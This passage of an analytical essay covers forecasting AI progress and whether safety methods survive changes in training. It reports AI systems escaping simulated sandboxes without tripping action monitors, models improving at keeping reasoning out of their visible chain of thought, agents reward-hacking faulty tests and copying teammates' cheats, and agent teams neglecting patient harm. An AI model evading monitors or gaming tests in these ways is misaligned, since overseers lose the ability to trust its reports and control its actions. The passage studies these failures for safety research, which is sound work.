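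Their main measure compares how much chip time a model and the expert need to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15–4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

But the final scores, which don't account for how quickly a model reached them, show no such break. They doubled relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months throughout. So whether the same attempts show a dramatic acceleration or steady growth depends on the measure.

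Diminishing returns could explain this, because once progress has slowed, a small gain in quality can save a lot of time. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours and reaches 95% of their final score in the first 20. A model that is only about 5% better at every stage would match the expert's final score after 20 hours, so it would count as twice as efficient.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. Their errors have shrunk steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, and the trend would close 90% of the gap to the best achievable accuracy only by October 2030. General ability didn't leap either. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Together with the doubling times, this implies that the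 index rose by about

15.7 / 14.0 ≈ 1.1 points a month before and 4.6 / 3.0 ≈ 1.5 after

which is faster, but nowhere near the almost fivefold acceleration in the multiplier.

The break is also a change in the rate of progress, with no single model far above the trend line. AI Impacts found similar changes in older technologies. For example, the airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. A change in rate gives people more warning than a sudden jump, but a forecast based on the old rate becomes steadily less accurate.

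Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined existing parts, and none introduced a new part. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours of chip time more than the limits of AI.

Models do less well on other tests of research judgement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models picked the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature as it stood in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Part of the difference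 may be that *TasteVal* gives quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the two models they tested lost about half or more of their multiplier, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems.

AI has therefore improved very quickly at one part of research judgement and more slowly at others. This fits the DeepMind plan's assumption that sudden gains won't be too general. This ability also matters because it helps produce the next round of gains.

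### The mathematical results of 2026

The most striking recent case is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' method gives a rough size for this jump. If at most 31 of the problems fell in those 34 years, the old rate was no more than 31/34 ≈ 0.91 a year. Resolving 32 then took at least

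32 / 0.91 ≈ 35 years

of progress at the old rate, and it happened in half a year. That is at least a moderate discontinuity. Even if every year had equalled the record, 32 problems would have taken eight years.

Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens described one of the October results as something he had thought was "complete science fiction". Before the wave, Scientific American had reported that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems. But there had been signs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that mathematicians were already using AI in 2025 to do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months.

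The results also came in stages. Adamczewski and Bloom recount in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an OpenAI system disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026. In July a mathematician used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and in August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems. On 6 October it released papers on 372 problems at once, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. This progress was very fast, but people who were watching in May had some months of warning.

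The October release contained so many results partly because OpenAI tried so many problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Of the 372 in the release, the model fully solved 63%, or about 234, and proved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. A company with a moderately successful prover can make a serious attempt at 4,000 major problems in far less time than any group of mathematicians could, and if it publishes the results together, they look like a single event.

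The effort on each problem was small, though. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100–$1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. Companies could have afforded this years earlier, but the models of the time would have produced very little. Better models are also the reason each attempt cost so little.

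One result took more effort. OpenAI's model showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, can't lie in a certain strip that nobody had been able to rule out. OpenAI said this did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was again an intermediate step, and it came out about six weeks before the full proof.

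To separate ability from effort, researchers have to give different models the same problems and the same budget. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which they chose for interest and difficulty. At $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or two of them, and four other AI systems solved none. This suggests a difference in ability, but a weak one. A system exactly as good as Astra would still have about a

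(66/68)⁶⁸ ≈ 13%

chance of solving none.

They also cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that in reports of AI mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not." Counts of solved problems are also hard to interpret, because they can rise when someone finds an old solution in the literature. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the main website during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but people had solved some of them years before and nobody had noticed.

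The rest of the explanation is that a proof is all or nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical problem on OpenAI's list needs 30 difficult steps. A model that gets each one right 79% of the time solves

4,000 × 0.79³⁰ ≈ 3 problems

while one that gets each right 91% of the time solves

4,000 × 0.91³⁰ ≈ 236

which is close to the real number. An improvement from 79% to 91% could easily come from a year or so of steady progress. The number of problems solved would still rise about seventyfold.

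The three explanations are compatible. Models' ability probably rose quickly but without a leap, which let them start completing whole proofs and made attempts cheap enough to run by the thousand. OpenAI could test this by giving its older models the same 4,000 problems with the same computing budget and scoring partial progress. If the older models made almost no progress, the case for a real leap would be much stronger.

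The data fit poorly with another possible explanation, that AI is good only at finding counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%.

People who extrapolated the number of famous problems solved each year would have been completely wrong about 2026. Extrapolating models' scores on easier mathematics would have worked better, although forecasters would still have had to guess the score at which models would start solving famous problems. Both projections would have been surprise-free, and choosing the right trend was harder than extrapolating it.

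### Steady returns to effort, sudden change in time

Even if AI never leaps relative to the effort that goes into it, it could still change very suddenly by the calendar. In the growth model that Shah and colleagues borrow from economics, whether it does depends on the ratio

r = λ / β

which compares the returns to extra research effort (λ) with how quickly new ideas get harder to find (β). If r is above 1, software progress accelerates without limit in the model. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

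Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling also takes more work. To see which effect wins, set λ at 1, so that twice the workforce does research twice as fast, and let the first doubling take a year:

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 2.30 times | 1.15 times | 21 years |
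| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6 years |

If r is 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than about nine years, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite at that point. But the work needed for each doubling still grows by the same modest proportion each time, so a chart of efficiency against research effort has no break.

Epoch AI estimated the value of 0.83 for computer chess, based on the development of Stockfish. By this estimate, chess software would not have taken off even if it had been able to do its own research. But one game-playing program is weak evidence about AI in general, and a small change in r can reverse the answer. It would also be hard to tell early on whether r was above the threshold for AI. The first three doublings would take about 3.5 years with r at 0.83 and 2.7 years with r at 1.2, and noisy data could easily hide that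 difference.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into two existing forecasts, and call the results naive extrapolations. One of these forecasts, the AI Futures Model from Kokotajlo's group, includes the possibility that better research judgement alone could make each round of progress faster than the last. With Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, the three-month doubling raised the chance of this from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. These figures assume that judgement about which problems to work on improves as fast as the choice of experiments, which *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* give some reason to doubt. They also extend a trend based on less than a year of data.

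The second forecast, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, concerns when algorithmic progress would sustain itself. In their model, this requires each extra point on the Epoch index to raise effective research effort by about 15%, and they estimate that each point raises it by about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that choosing experiments better could close the gap over most of the plausible range, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. The timing of any self-sustaining progress may therefore depend as much on when companies stop relying on human researchers as on how quickly the models improve.

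## Whether safety findings survive a change in training or use

Even if AI capabilities rise smoothly, knowledge about how to keep AI safe can go out of date. In 2018 Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, used city horses to illustrate this. New York had more than 100,000 of them in the 1890s, and their manure threatened public health. Businesses formed to cart it away, but once motor vehicles replaced the horses, nobody needed a better way to remove it. Collisions were still a danger, but airbags have little in common with the methods people used against runaway horses.

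A new technology can remove the problem that safety researchers are working on, or leave the problem in place and make their solutions useless. Gauthier argued that safety work transfers to later systems only if the concepts it assumes still apply to them. His list of such concepts included reinforcement learning, learning by small adjustments to a model's numbers, and a clear division between training a system and using it. He expected most of the list to be obsolete within decades.

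Companies still used all three to make their leading models in 2026, so findings about one generation of language models had a good chance of applying to the next. Some did, but others went out of date within months, so Gauthier's condition isn't sufficient, though it may be necessary.

### Written reasoning as a safety resource

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023, and the first such models reached the public in 2024. Developers wanted more capable models, but the method also produced written reasoning that overseers could read. Few earlier plans relied on having such text. In Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn, for example, the researchers judge the AI by its behavior.

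*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to a model's reasoning do better than those with access only to its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. But in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already called this opportunity for monitoring fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. The group included Pachocki and Rohin Shah, and its members came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and several other organisations.

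*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight would probably erode without intervention. By December UK AISI had measured a decline, which makes the forecast a useful counterexample to the idea that nobody can foresee a break in a safety trait, although some changes came faster than the researchers expected.

One of UK AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about six minutes. Shah defended visible reasoning on the grounds that hard problems force a model to write down some of its thinking, and this result means problems must be harder before that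 happens. A plan to deceive a company for weeks would presumably still take much more thought than a 40-minute problem.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI doesn't report how often models leave such content out in ordinary use.

Watching actions is the obvious fallback if reasoning becomes unreadable, but that has become less reliable too. UK AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert. The figure for earlier models was under 15%. Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, even though its safeguards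 were off, so undetected escapes made up

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A newer model, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32%, so the trend is not perfectly steady.

### Why ordinary progress makes reasoning harder to read

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the decline to several ordinary parts of AI development. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied two rough indicators: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next token) falls. Some architecture changes also improve it, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its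 writing.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither indicator measures monitorability directly. A model that could hide its reasoning might still write it all down. But they expect the combined effect to make models harder to monitor as developers scale them up. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so a company that continues its usual work will tend to lose some of the readable reasoning it depends on.

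draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and wants every leading company to publish its own figures. The link also has a consequence for Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss, because perplexity is simply another way of expressing that loss. A limit would probably slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, but a shift to more reinforcement learning could offset some of the benefit.

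The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning changed direction within a year. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more post-training (the training after pretraining) and more time to think. OpenAI called this good news because it suggested that models would also struggle to hide things from monitors. By November, however, it looked as though reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, could increase control. Both results could be right, since the studies may have covered different models and training recipes. But someone extrapolating from the March result would have expected more reinforcement learning to reduce control.

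Developers may be able to restore some of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. Their measure is based on mutual information, which in its simplest form is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where C is the written reasoning, Y is the answer, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, which is two bits of uncertainty. If reading its reasoning narrows the possibilities to two, one bit remains, so the reasoning carried one bit of information.

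Bakker and Anwar tried this method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and it helped in every case. It avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to hide things. But reasoning can reveal what a model is about to do without revealing why. Their results don't settle whether the method would work on a model as good at unwritten reasoning as Astra. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

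### From one model to a team

Most alignment tests involve a single agent working for a single user. The results may no longer apply when a company has several copies of the same model work together, even though the training method hasn't changed.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared lone agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating n of the 100 test patients gave an average cost of

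[4,000n + 500(100 − n)] / 100 = 500 + 35n dollars.

The budget allowed treatment for at most 14 patients, but 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to either leave at least half of them untreated or overspend.

On the sepsis task, teams usually sacrificed more patients than a lone agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these differences by testing only lone agents, and would have been badly wrong about Mythos Preview on the sepsis task after testing teams on the news task.

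The lone agent is a debatable standard, because the instructions also included the budget, so a team that kept to it wasn't disobeying anyone. But the reason for the gap suggests that teams often failed to consider the choice properly. Their members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the lone agents' advantage shrank by 84% on the sepsis task, but by much less on the news task. Agents tended to stay within their own assignments, which is usually what developers want from them.

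Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a different failure in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. In the main model Vaid tested, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed.

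Simple arithmetic shows why the 7% could be so misleading. Suppose 16 agents work separately in a first round and each cheats with a probability of 7%. The chance that at least one of them cheats is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%.

If all of them then see that the cheat passed, and 94% copy it, the average share of cheaters in the second round is about 65%.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

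Some of the cheating had little to do with working in a team. When Vaid added one sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Better tests of single agents could therefore have found part of the problem, if testers had thought to vary what the agents knew about grading. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, so these cheating rates may not apply to teams in ordinary use.

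Further problems arise when agents work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday tasks in which users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

### Tools for looking inside a network

If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers can try to read the network's internal activity instead, which is the aim of interpretability research. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include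 the decline of visible reasoning and the need to investigate real incidents in which models had misbehaved.

Explaining a network completely had also proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used tools that do this in monitors for its products. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

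The shorter horizon makes the work less vulnerable to a change of method, because a tool meant to be useful within 18 months only has to suit the systems of that period. But it also leaves fewer people working on general understanding that might have stayed useful after today's networks are replaced. This is a loss only if full explanations would have carried over to other systems, and nobody knows whether they would have.

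The tools themselves depend on present architectures to different degrees. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, shows what concepts a network represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of numbers recording how a small change in one set of values would affect another set. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text:

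J̄ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N.

The result is one fixed conversion per layer, which turns the layer's activity into a list of tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, but it still produces only one conversion per layer. This suits a network whose weights stay fixed and whose layers each run once per token. In a looped network like Astra's, the same layer may do different things on each pass, so researchers would probably need a separate conversion for every pass. A list of tokens also can't easily express a concept that has no word.

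Using a probe requires fewer assumptions. Researchers record a network's activity in two known situations, take the average for each, and measure how far new activity lies from one average towards the other. Vaid used a probe to test whether a small open model treated a teammate's accepted cheat as permission. On a scale from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent told it could cheat, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlap. Probes could work on many kinds of network, but researchers have to train a new probe for each model and know in advance what they are looking for.

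### Knowledge that carried over

The concept of reward hacking has survived several changes of method. Vaid traces it to work from 2016, before large language models existed, and it still described the agents of 2026 well. Some findings about people also applied to AI agents. In 1968, psychologists described diffusion of responsibility after studying bystanders who each left it to somebody else to help in an emergency, and Srinivasan and colleagues found much the same behaviour in AI teams. Vaid predicted from research on social norms that agents would copy a cheat more often if the system had approved it. They did, and adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the approval cut copying from 96% to 68%.

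Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a familiar remedy for diffusion of responsibility. They had the manager write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back to roughly the level of a lone agent. It did nearly as well on the news task, where one model remained 8 points behind. Several other sensible ideas, such as having agents review one another's work, did not reliably help.

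So general explanations of why things go wrong transferred much better than measurements of how often they do. This may be partly because language models learn from human writing, in which case research on people would be less useful for Byrnes's brain-like AGI. But any system that follows its assignments closely could ignore a problem outside them, even if it had never imitated a person.

Some good behaviour also carried over. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A developer can't assume that a model's honesty in one setting will carry over to another setting or to the next version.

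### Continual learning and reasoning without words

Researchers already discuss two changes that would affect safety methods in different ways. The first is continual learning, in which a model would keep updating its weights as it worked. The second is that a model could do most of its reasoning in internal activity that it never turns into text, like the neuralese in *AI 2027*. Either change could happen while developers kept using large neural networks and reinforcement learning.

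| Safety method | If models keep learning in use | If models reason without words |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Results gradually go out of date | Tests still measure behaviour but reveal less about its causes |
| Reading visible reasoning | Still works if models go on writing it | Mostly stops working |
| Jacobian lens | Researchers have to refit it as the network changes | Helps only with concepts that tokens can express |
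| Probes | Researchers have to retrain them as the network changes | Still work if researchers know what to look for |
| Watching actions | Still works, though what counts as normal may shift | Still works, without written evidence of intent |

Reasoning without words may arrive gradually, since models are already doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. A gradual change would give developers time to measure it, and to test and improve probes and action monitors before they have to rely on them once written reasoning is no longer useful.

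Continual learning would undermine a more basic assumption, the separation of training from use, which Gauthier listed in 2018. A company can do its testing before release because the numbers in the model's network stay fixed afterward. With continual learning they would keep changing, so the company would have to keep testing the model for as long as people used it. Continual learning could also cause goal drift, which Google DeepMind's plan leaves for later.

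Vaid's experiments give a small example of how behavior can change with use. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new conversation removed most of the effect because the earlier conversation had not changed the model itself. However, in the networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

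A model that learned continually might carry a habit of cheating from one task to the next. It might also carry over a correction, if someone caught the cheating and the model learned the right lesson. Developers could test this by letting a small model update itself after each problem, correcting its cheating in half the runs, and comparing how often it cheats a hundred problems later with and without correction.

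## Whether planning for an unspecified break helps

Researchers can already describe AI systems that learn continually or reason without words, so they can test safety methods against both. Preparing for a change that nobody has described is harder. Since Shell's early scenarios, planners in business, economics and environmental policy have devised several ways to do it, though there is little proof that these methods work.

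### Looking for surprises

In a chapter of *Sustainable development of the biosphere* (1986), Harvey Brooks, a physicist who studied science policy, sorted surprises into three kinds. Some are single events, such as the 1973 oil shock or the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Others are breaks in long-term trends, such as the stagflation of the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. The third kind is new information about something already under way, such as the discovery that gases from spray cans were destroying ozone.

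AI has recently produced an example of each. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. From December 2025, models' ability to choose experiments improved much faster than before. Lawmakers' computation thresholds had already become a poor guide to ability by the time Jared Kaplan disclosed how little computation most of the year's Claude models had needed. An emergency procedure would help with the first example but not with the thresholds, which outsiders could judge properly only after a company published its figures.

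*Imaginable surprise in global change science* (Schneider, Turner and Garriga, 1998) uses "imaginable surprise" to mean an event that some people anticipate but most do not. By this definition, brain-like AGI would be an imaginable surprise.

Some planners collect wild cards, which van 't Klooster and Haasnoot (2020) describe as unlikely, high-impact events that may come before a sudden break. Planners look for these outside the system they normally study, but they can also follow slower changes inside it. In the Dutch delta, for example, water managers track sea-level rise, the frequency of storm surges, and how often alarms go off to close the storm barriers. They can decide in advance which readings would call for stronger defences, without having to predict the date of the next great flood.

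A list of dramatic events can miss a gradual break. *Critical and strategic factors for scenario development and discontinuity tracing* uses the term "hidden discontinuity" for a break that comes from a slow process or several individually unspectacular trends. The decline of readable reasoning in AI is an example. Much of it came from ordinary pretraining improvements that made models slightly better at predicting text, which nobody would have listed as a wild card.

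Most scenario writers start from the present, but those who use backcasting start from a future situation and work out how the world could get there (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003, *An updated scenario typology*). Planners mostly use backcasting for futures they want, such as sustainable transport by 2020. The Aspen Global Change Institute's workshop on climate surprises recommended it for unwelcome futures too.

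Byrnes fears that a team of 15 could train a superintelligence without anyone noticing. If we work backwards from that outcome, the team must have had a working algorithm, months of partly successful experiments before that, some chips, and a reason not to publish. A company renting out the chips probably wouldn't have noticed, because a $13,000 training run is tiny. Former colleagues, or people who had read the team's earlier papers, might have noticed something. Working backwards in this way helps identify possible sources of warning, though it doesn't make Byrnes's scenario any more likely.

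The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted to replace probability with a scale of surprise. Derbyshire explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that a person imagines an outcome and asks how surprised they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do now. The answer ranges from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, to complete astonishment. For each course of action, the person then focuses on one good and one bad outcome, chosen because a lot is at stake and neither would be very surprising.

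Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a planner gives language models an 80% chance of leading to the first superintelligence and a brain-like method 20%. If a colleague then thinks of a third method, at least one of the first two has to lose some probability, although nobody has learned anything new about either. On Shackle's scale, all three can score zero surprise. But a company with three unsurprising futures still doesn't know how to divide its budget between them.

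Shackle saw an "essential unity" between his theory and Shell's scenarios. Derbyshire also writes that those scenarios gave Shell an advantage over its rivals, but Wilkinson and Kupers could not confirm that they did.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method called robust decision making, which doesn't require people to agree on how likely each future is. The planner starts with a plan, defines failure, lists what is uncertain, and tests the plan against a great many combinations of those uncertain factors, usually by computer. The planner then looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plan, and repeats the process.

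A company that lets AI agents work on its own software might plan to prevent sabotage by having one monitor read the agents' reasoning and another watch their actions. It would consider the plan a failure if more than 5% of sabotage attempts went unnoticed.

The company doesn't know how many attempts the reasoning will reveal, or whether the two monitors tend to miss the same ones. To keep the example simple, we can assume the second monitor misses 45% of attempts, which is how often Claude Mythos 5.2 evaded UK AISI's action monitor when trying to escape from the weakest sandbox. The other numbers are invented.

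| Attempts that the reasoning reveals | Unnoticed, if each monitor's misses are independent | Unnoticed, if the monitors miss the same attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 70% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 45% |
| 0% | 45% | 45% |

The plan succeeds only when the reasoning reveals about 90% of attempts and the monitors miss attempts independently of each other. That independence is doubtful, because a model that is good at hiding its intentions in writing may also be good at hiding them in its actions.

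The company therefore changes the plan, restricting the agents' permissions so tightly that 90% of sabotage attempts can't succeed, whether or not anyone notices them. If the restrictions work equally well on attempts the monitors miss, every figure in the table falls by nine tenths. The worst becomes 4.5%, and the plan now succeeds in every case.

The company then searches for failures again. When the reasoning reveals nothing, the restrictions have to stop at least

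1 − 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 89%

of attempts. The company therefore knows what to test hardest, and it knows that an agent able to get around its restrictions would ruin the plan.

The company didn't have to predict a training method. Either neuralese or a brain-like AGI would create the conditions in the bottom row, and the company could find the weakness without having heard of either. But planners can discover only failures that involve the things they chose to vary. In this example, the company would miss an agent that talked an employee into lifting the restrictions. Kahn and Wiener's eight variations had the same limitation.

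### How seldom scenario studies include a break

Scenarios became popular partly as an alternative to forecasts that extended existing trends. Yet van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, found that scenario studies do not routinely consider discontinuity. He thought organisations would do better to foster a "culture of curiosity" about the future than simply to commission a study.

*Imagining Sustainability* (Sondeijker, 2009) cites several reviews that reached similar conclusions. One comparison of scenarios from the 1990s found that many assumed current conditions would last for decades. Another judged the overwhelming majority to be conventional and based on trends. Brooks thought analysts knew the weaknesses of surprise-free thinking well but had no usable method for dealing with them.

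The problem persists, according to *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper on scenarios for the world's society and environment. One influential set of emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. When researchers later designed its successors, some colleagues urged them to include radical political change or unexpectedly fast technological progress, but mostly failed to persuade them.

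*Global Discontinuity* gives four reasons. Many scenario writers believe the world changes gradually, or that surprises average out in the long run. Scientists are reluctant to speculate. Governments take part in many of these studies and have to agree on the result, which favours futures that all of them find acceptable. And modellers rely on equations fitted to the past, which can't represent a change in a society's structure.

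These explanations are plausible, but they come from the writers' experience in the field rather than a systematic count. The paper also overstates its case when it calls essential continuity arguably the least plausible future of all. By Kahn and Wiener's reasoning, continuity can be very unlikely and still be more likely than any particular break.

The four reasons only partly fit AI. Computation is easy to chart, which may help explain why official AI scenarios mostly vary the pace of progress. Reluctance to speculate is a less convincing explanation, because the field produced *AI 2027*, a speculative scenario.

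Sondeijker proposed a method called TRANSCE that begins with discontinuity. Participants identify what is blocking structural change, imagine a future they would like, and then work out which changes would lead there and who could bring them about. The scenarios are meant to inspire action, which Sondeijker considers more important than realism. That may suit a group trying to reform health care, but it suits threat models much less well, because people use them to decide whether a danger is real enough to spend money on.

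### Whether these exercises change decisions or accuracy

In a survey of Dutch government departments and related research institutes, more than 90% of respondents said they used scenarios. *Using scenarios for environmental nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), by PBL, the Dutch government's environmental research agency, cites this survey but adds that people don't always use scenarios as intended. An official who quotes a scenario to support a decision already made would still count as a user.

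The European Environment Agency reviewed evaluations of scenario planning, several of which credited the method with helping organisations develop robust strategies. The agency also found that scenarios have less impact when they identify a threat for which there is no viable response. This is a serious problem for warnings of an unspecified break in AI, because a company that learns only that something unknown may replace language models has nothing to act on. Robust decision making is more promising in this respect because it ends with a change to the plan.

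There is less evidence about accuracy, and some of it is discouraging. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described experiments in which experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The more ways they imagined an outcome could happen, the more probable they thought it was, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

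Other methods have problems too. The National Academies' *Exploring the Future*, a chapter on planning for sustainability, warns that strategic games can be very good at teaching lessons that don't apply to the real world. Extrapolation works well when a trend reflects deep causes, but a forecaster who doesn't understand those causes can't know when it will stop working. Expert opinion can also be badly wrong. A 1968 survey of 113 atmospheric scientists found all of them optimistic about the prospects for modifying the weather. Thirty years later, the techniques were either abandoned or still scientifically unproven.

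If Tetlock's result also holds for AI, writing vivid stories about new paradigms would be a poor way to estimate how likely one is. The stories could still help a company find weaknesses in its plan, since a weakness is real regardless of how the company found it.

### What preparation would be worth

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues object to preparing for an unspecified break because they think useful protections require a basic model of how developers will build AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, another team at the company, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treat a paradigm shift as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, but they think predicting such shifts is close to impossible. The two positions are compatible because a shift may matter a great deal even though there may be no sensible way to prepare for it in detail.

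A simple calculation shows what this objection depends on. Let p be the probability of a break. Suppose that preparing costs c if no break comes and saves b, after covering its own cost, if one does. Preparation pays on average when

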